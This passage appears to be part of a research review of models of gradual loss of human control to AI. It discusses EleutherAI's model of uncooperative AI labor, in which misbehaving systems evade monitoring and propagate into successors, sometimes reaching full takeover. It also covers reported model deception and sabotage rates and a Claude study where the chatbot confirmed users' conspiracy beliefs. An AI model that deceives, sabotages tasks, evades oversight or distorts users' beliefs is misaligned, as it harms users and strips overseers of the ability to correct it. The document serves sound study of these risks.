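With two AI members, people still have a majority, but they can win a vote without AI support only if all three of them agree. The number of all-human coalitions is a useful early warning because it drops from ten to four with the first replacement, while the number of human seats falls by one with each replacement.

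Moon and Boudreaux distinguish three ways in which people can lose power. Institutions can remove people from decisions, give AI systems a say in them, or let AI systems choose which options people see. The last is the hardest to notice. If an AI system narrows fifty proposals to three for a committee of five people, the members still hold every vote, but they never learn about the other 47.

Moon and Boudreaux also identify a terminal state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. The state exists in the mathematics, so researchers can measure how far a real institution is from it. But to predict that a society will reach it, they would also need to know how coalitions change over time and how often those changes reverse.

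Who belongs to the last coalition also matters. Under an ordinary committee rule, five people who must agree unanimously form a single minimal coalition. A small group of human rulers could also form one, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* considers this concentration of power more likely than a loss of control by everyone.

The arrangement of coalitions also doesn't explain why people could never leave the terminal state. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this state hypothetical and gives three reasons why it might be irreversible. The AI systems in charge would have to decide to give power back. People might no longer have the skills to take it back. Removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complicated. The first reason depends on what the AI systems aim at, and the second on whether people can rebuild lost skills. The third makes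 a return expensive but not impossible.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organizations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. A tax office, for example, could work without AI for one week a year and record which tasks its staff can no longer do. If it then retrained them and repeated the test, it would learn how fast lost capacity returns, which is the rate missing from Sahoo's equation.

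## How far can the simulated numbers and dates be trusted?

A modeler could use results from a test like the tax office's, instead of a guess, to set how fast lost skills return. Setting parameters from data is called calibration. Few people who model drift have such data, so most choose plausible values and then run a sensitivity analysis, varying the values to see how much the results change. Sahoo, for example, uses slow, medium and fast rates of skill loss.

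Calibration can fail even when data exist, because different parameter values may fit the same observations. Modelers call such parameters unidentifiable. In the equation from the first section, human control erodes at a yearly rate k and people rebuild what is missing at a rate r. If control has fallen to 90 percent of its original level and is dropping by 3 percentage points a year, all three rows below fit the data.

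| k | r | Control after 1 year | After 5 years | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.033 | 0 | 87% | 76% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 87% | 81% | 75% |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 88% | 86% | 86% |

After a year, the three cases differ by less than one percentage point, and ordinary measurement error would hide that difference. But in the first case people eventually lose all control, while in the last the decline is nearly over.

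### A simulation that does not try to forecast

Some modelers only want to find out what a mechanism could do. In *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, Di Santi and Florida (2026) simulate 1,000 workers who learn quickly alone but slowly with AI, and who lose skills they don't practice. They call the simulation a "stylized computational testbed" and describe its validity as "structural and diagnostic rather than predictive."

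Di Santi and Florida mainly measure how far people and AI together outperform the better of the two alone. If a person diagnoses 70 percent of faults correctly, an AI system 80 percent and the two together 92 percent, the gain is 12 points on 80, or 15 percent. They tried 2,640 combinations of parameters and never found a positive gain, even when they assumed that using AI made people more skilled.

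A simulated worker who uses AI gets the AI's result, so the overall score is an average of the worker's and the AI's success rates, weighted by how often workers use AI. If workers succeed 60 percent of the time, the AI succeeds 80 percent of the time, and workers use it for half of their tasks, the overall score is 70 percent. No choice of parameters can raise the overall score above the higher of the two success rates.

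Di Santi and Florida then added a term that lets a worker's skill improve the AI's result. With this term, 556 of 1,215 runs had a positive gain. They conclude that preventing skill loss is not enough, and that people must also contribute to the joint result. That is sensible advice, but the simulation is not independent evidence for it, because the first version ruled out a gain and the second added a term that made one possible. The 2,640 runs all share the assumption that mattered, so they are not a thorough test of robustness.

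### EleutherAI's two pools of AI labor

*Dynamical models of AI governability* (2026), from the research group EleutherAI, models the AI labor that goes into building the next generation of AI. Its main author, David Johnston, presents it as a proof of concept for one part of an early warning system for loss of control. The model divides this labor into two pools. Cooperative work helps people oversee and correct AI systems, and tends to produce successors that do the same. Uncooperative work makes oversight harder, and tends to produce successors that make it even harder.

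Uncooperative work starts at 5 percent of the total. Four quantities largely determine what happens next:

- Leakage is the fraction of cooperative work that accidentally produces uncooperative successors. The central estimate is 0.062.
- Self-propagation is how well uncooperative work reproduces itself compared with cooperative work. The central case treats them as equal.
- Monitoring coverage is the fraction of misbehavior that developers detect, which EleutherAI puts at about half today. People and cooperative AI systems improve it, while growing complexity and deliberate evasion reduce it.
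- The fix rate is how fast developers correct the misbehavior they have detected.

In the central case, the uncooperative share rises to about 25 percent and stays there. EleutherAI treats a share above 10 percent as high risk, though it calls that threshold somewhat arbitrary.

The published equations show why the uncooperative share of AI labor stops at 25 percent. At that point, 75 of every 100 units are cooperative, and they add about 4.7 units to the uncooperative pool. The 25 uncooperative units reproduce themselves, bringing that pool to 29.7. Developers have by then fixed about 19 percent of misbehavior, so roughly 24 uncooperative units remain. Fixing also destroys some work, which reduces total output to about 96, and 24 out of 96 is again 25 percent. This arithmetic can be checked by hand, so the plateau can't come from a coding error like the one in the simulation of competing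 laboratories.

### Small changes that reverse the result

In Sahoo's equation, capacity could only fall. The end point in EleutherAI's model depends on its parameters, and it is very sensitive to leakage. Its equations give these results when everything else stays at its central value:

| Leakage | Final uncooperative share |
|---|---|
| 0.031 (half the central estimate) | Just under 10% |
| 0.050 | 18% |
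| 0.062 (central estimate) | 25% |
| 0.070 | 32% |
| 0.083 | 100% |

Leakage has such a large effect because uncooperative work weakens monitoring, which lets more uncooperative work survive. Without self-propagation, leakage at the central rate would never raise the share of uncooperative work much above 5 percent.

EleutherAI's estimates of leakage from human work range from 0.062 to 0.083. The low estimate leads to a plateau at 25 percent, and the high estimate leads to a complete takeover. EleutherAI's central case assumes that AI systems leak at the same rate as people.

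The share can also fall below 10 percent if uncooperative work propagates itself about 30 percent less well than other work, if developers invest about three times as much in monitoring, or if they fix known problems about six times as fast. On its own, even an extremely high fix rate leaves the share at about 8 percent, because developers can only correct problems they have noticed.

The largest difference comes from how much misbehavior is assumed to propagate itself. EleutherAI assumes that all observed misbehavior does. It concedes that this isn't true of today's systems, but expects it to become truer as they improve. If only a tenth of misbehavior propagates itself, the uncooperative share ends at about 1.5 percent. Nobody has measured the real fraction, so the same model can be used to justify either alarm or reassurance.

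### One observation, three futures

EleutherAI estimates that developers currently observe misbehavior about 2.5 percent of the time. It bases this partly on OpenAI's monitoring of several models, which found deception rates between 1.6 and 4.8 percent. It also uses Google DeepMind's tests, in which models sabotaged 2 to 3 percent of simulated tasks, and far fewer when the scenarios were more natural.

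The observed rate is the true rate multiplied by monitoring coverage. EleutherAI considers any coverage from 30 to 90 percent plausible. The table shows the results of EleutherAI's equations for three values in that range. Like EleutherAI's central case, it assumes that coverage would stay at today's level if nearly all AI labor remained cooperative.

| Misbehavior detected today | True rate today | Implied leakage | Final uncooperative share |
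|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.8% | 0.05 | 6% |
| 50% | 5% | 0.06 | About 25% |
| 30% | 8.3% | 0.09 | 100% |

All the rows fit the observed 2.5 percent equally well. More data of the same kind would make that figure more precise but would not help anyone choose between the rows.

The leakage estimate also depends on the fix rate. If developers fix problems more slowly than EleutherAI thinks, they are removing less misbehavior, so either less must be leaking in to produce a given level, or today's level is less steady than it is in the model.

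The fix rate comes from five of Anthropic's published model reports, in which scores for known kinds of misbehavior halved about every four months. The scores are on an audit scale and don't count how often models misbehave.

### Testing old models with new audits

To separate these cases, EleutherAI proposes that developers save old models and the tasks they worked on, then audit them again as auditing methods improve. Suppose an audit finds misbehavior in 2.5 percent of an old model's tasks, and later audits of the same tasks find 3.6, 4.4, 4.8 and 4.9 percent. The results seem to be levelling off near 5 percent, which suggests that the first audit caught about half of the misbehavior. But they could also level off because auditors had stopped finding better methods, in which case the true rate could be higher and the first audit could have caught less than half.

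EleutherAI reports support for only one of the drift model's predictions, that newer audits will find more misbehavior in an unchanged AI model. In Anthropic's reports, the misbehavior score does tend to rise when a later report scores the same AI model again with a newer audit. This is a weak test of the drift model because almost any account in which auditing improves would predict the same thing, and because EleutherAI checked the prediction against results that already existed. The scores would still have risen even if the drift model's plateau at 25 percent were badly wrong.

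EleutherAI also uses audits to define uncooperative behavior, which is any behavior that a sufficiently mature later audit would flag. It acknowledges that this is a proxy for what developers would want on reflection. The model therefore leaves out any kind of harm that audits keep missing.

### What the 35 percent means

EleutherAI also ran the model hundreds of times, drawing seven parameters at random from ranges it chose. The uncooperative share ended below 10 percent in 35 percent of the runs. The 35 percent figure depends on those ranges, so it can't be read as the chance that things go well.

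The 35 percent figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, and other equally defensible ranges would give a different one. In 18 percent of the draws, for example, leakage was drawn from a very high range, 0.22 to 0.95. If all those runs end badly, as the leakage table suggests, leaving them out would raise the figure to about 43 percent. The range for self-propagation, 0.85 to 1.35, leaves out the 30 percent disadvantage that would rescue the central case.

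Each run also assumes that leakage and self-propagation stay constant. When EleutherAI let them fluctuate, the share of runs that ended well fell to between 20 and 29 percent, depending on the size and pattern of the fluctuations. Periods that favor uncooperative AI can push its share past the threshold, and the periods that favor cooperative AI add little safety.

The assumption of a fixed policy probably biases the results in the opposite direction. Unlike Sahoo's equation, the model includes correction, but its simulated developers never increase their effort when they see more misbehavior. Above 10 percent, the model also leaves out uncooperative systems that fight back rather than just evade detection. EleutherAI considers it less informative in that range, where the model's central result lies.

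### Dates and warning signs

The model measures progress by how much AI labor has grown relative to the human labor that builds AI, so putting dates on its results requires a separate assumption about the speed of AI progress. In the central case, the uncooperative share passes 10 percent when AI labor is ten times human labor. EleutherAI assumes that the ratio is now one fifth, so AI labor must double between five and six times to reach that point. That takes about 28 months at EleutherAI's central estimate of five months per doubling, 17 months at three months per doubling, and 40 months at seven.

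The random runs vary much more. Among those that end above 20 percent, a quarter cross that level by the time AI labor is twice human labor, and another quarter cross it only after AI labor is 200 times human labor. The gradual pace is also partly an assumption, because the failure is abrupt if leakage jumps.

Observed misbehavior gives some warning of how a simulated run will end. EleutherAI compared observed misbehavior with today's level at the point where AI labor equals human labor. Of the runs at or below today's level, 60 percent ended well, compared with 29 percent of those above it. For the same comparison at the point where AI labor reached five times human labor, the figures were 79 and 22 percent.

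But for every good path, there was a bad one whose rate of observed misbehavior stayed within two percentage points of the good path's indefinitely. Not every bad path had such a close match, since about a third of all runs had moved more than a percentage point away from every good path by the time AI labor equaled human labor. Observed misbehavior can therefore justify an alarm, but a low rate of it can't rule out a bad path.

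EleutherAI recommends roughly tripling investment in safety and preparing to change course quickly when warnings appear. The first recommendation depends on the central estimates. The second is easier to defend because it makes sense for anyone who does not know which path they are on.

### Evidence from real chatbot use

Data on how AI affects people's control over their own lives are only starting to appear. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgment, or lead the user to hand over personal decisions.

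Severe risks were rare. The most common, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 percent). In some of these, Claude confirmed a user's belief that they were the target of a conspiracy. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 percent of those about software development.

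Sharma and colleagues mostly measured potential harm, because a transcript seldom shows what a user values or does afterward. They found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048 percent of conversations, and signs of actions that didn't fit the user's values in 0.018 percent. For example, some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and later told it they regretted doing so. These figures are probably too low, since many people who regret something never tell the chatbot.

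A separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations suggests that the problem grew between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear. Different people may have begun leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal crises.

The same ratings provide some direct evidence about approval as a proxy. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk, so a developer who trained a model purely on approval might reinforce such conversations. Approval seems to fail as a measure mainly when people don't notice the harm. Ratings were higher than average when users had adopted distorted beliefs, but lower when they had acted against their own values, probably because many of them already regretted it.

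Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 artificial prompts, selecting the answers it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering answers were. So the incentive in raw ratings may not carry over into training.

None of these figures can calibrate the models of gradual loss of control. Estimating Sahoo's yearly loss of capacity would require testing the same people or institutions repeatedly, but Sharma and colleagues examined single conversations with one company's product. They also exclude skill loss unless it affects a person's ability to understand a situation or act on their values, and they describe Kulveit and colleagues' scenario as a more permanent and structural kind of disempowerment. RAND's coalition measures come closer to that kind, but they need data on how institutions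 make decisions.

### Economic models that face real forecasts

Economists have worked on the same problem for longer. For most of the history of agent-based modeling, they modeled a generic economy and tried only to reproduce broad patterns, such as booms and busts. *Quantitative agent-based models* (Farmer, 2025) describes a newer kind of model that represents a particular economy at a particular time, so its forecasts can be tested against what happens.

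One of these models simulated the housing market in Washington, DC, with up to 100,000 households. The researchers could easily match house prices by adjusting the parameters, so a good fit proved little. They therefore set the parameters for each part of the model separately, using records such as census data and property listings, without looking at the price history they wanted to explain. The simulation covered 1997 to 2010.

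The simulation produced a housing bubble that peaked somewhat too early and too high. When the researchers kept lending rules as they were in 1997, the bubble almost disappeared. The simulation used the actual interest rates, lending practices and migration of those years, so it was not a pure forecast. But it tested whether the mechanism, with independently measured parameters, could reproduce what happened.

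Other researchers have tested forecasts on data they had not used to build the model. Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023), in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, built the first agent-based model that could compete with standard economic models in such tests. Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model*, extended that work to 38 countries. In 33 of those countries, their three-year forecasts had lower errors overall than both Poledna and colleagues' model and a simple statistical rule.

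According to INET Oxford, the economics institute where Farmer works, a 2025 survey by Robert Axtell and Farmer traces how such models came into practical use, and central banks increasingly rely on them. But while Farmer thinks the models can be as accurate as mainstream ones, he considers it an open question whether they can be more accurate.

Even economists have little data for the number of parameters they use. Farmer reports that the standard national time series contain only about 500 bytes of information once compressed, while a typical central bank model has 40 or 50 free parameters, which leaves roughly ten bytes for each. He proposes calibrating with records of individual households and firms. People who model loss of control are in a much worse position, because they have no completed case to fit their models to and few records of the individual components.

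A model can still forecast accurately without precedents. In May 2020, Farmer's team forecast that the pandemic would reduce British GDP by 21.5 percent in the second quarter, and the actual fall was 22.1 percent. They had no comparable pandemic from which to estimate parameters, but they knew which supplies each industry needed, how much stock it held and which workers could work from home. The forecast turned out not to depend much on the parameters they had guessed.

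The forecast also looked only a few months ahead, so the team could check it soon afterward. EleutherAI has made a similarly checkable prediction that, if safety effort stays the same, observed misbehavior should begin to curve upward as AI systems take over more of the work of building AI. A flat trend would count against the model only if safety effort had stayed the same, so someone would also have to record that effort.
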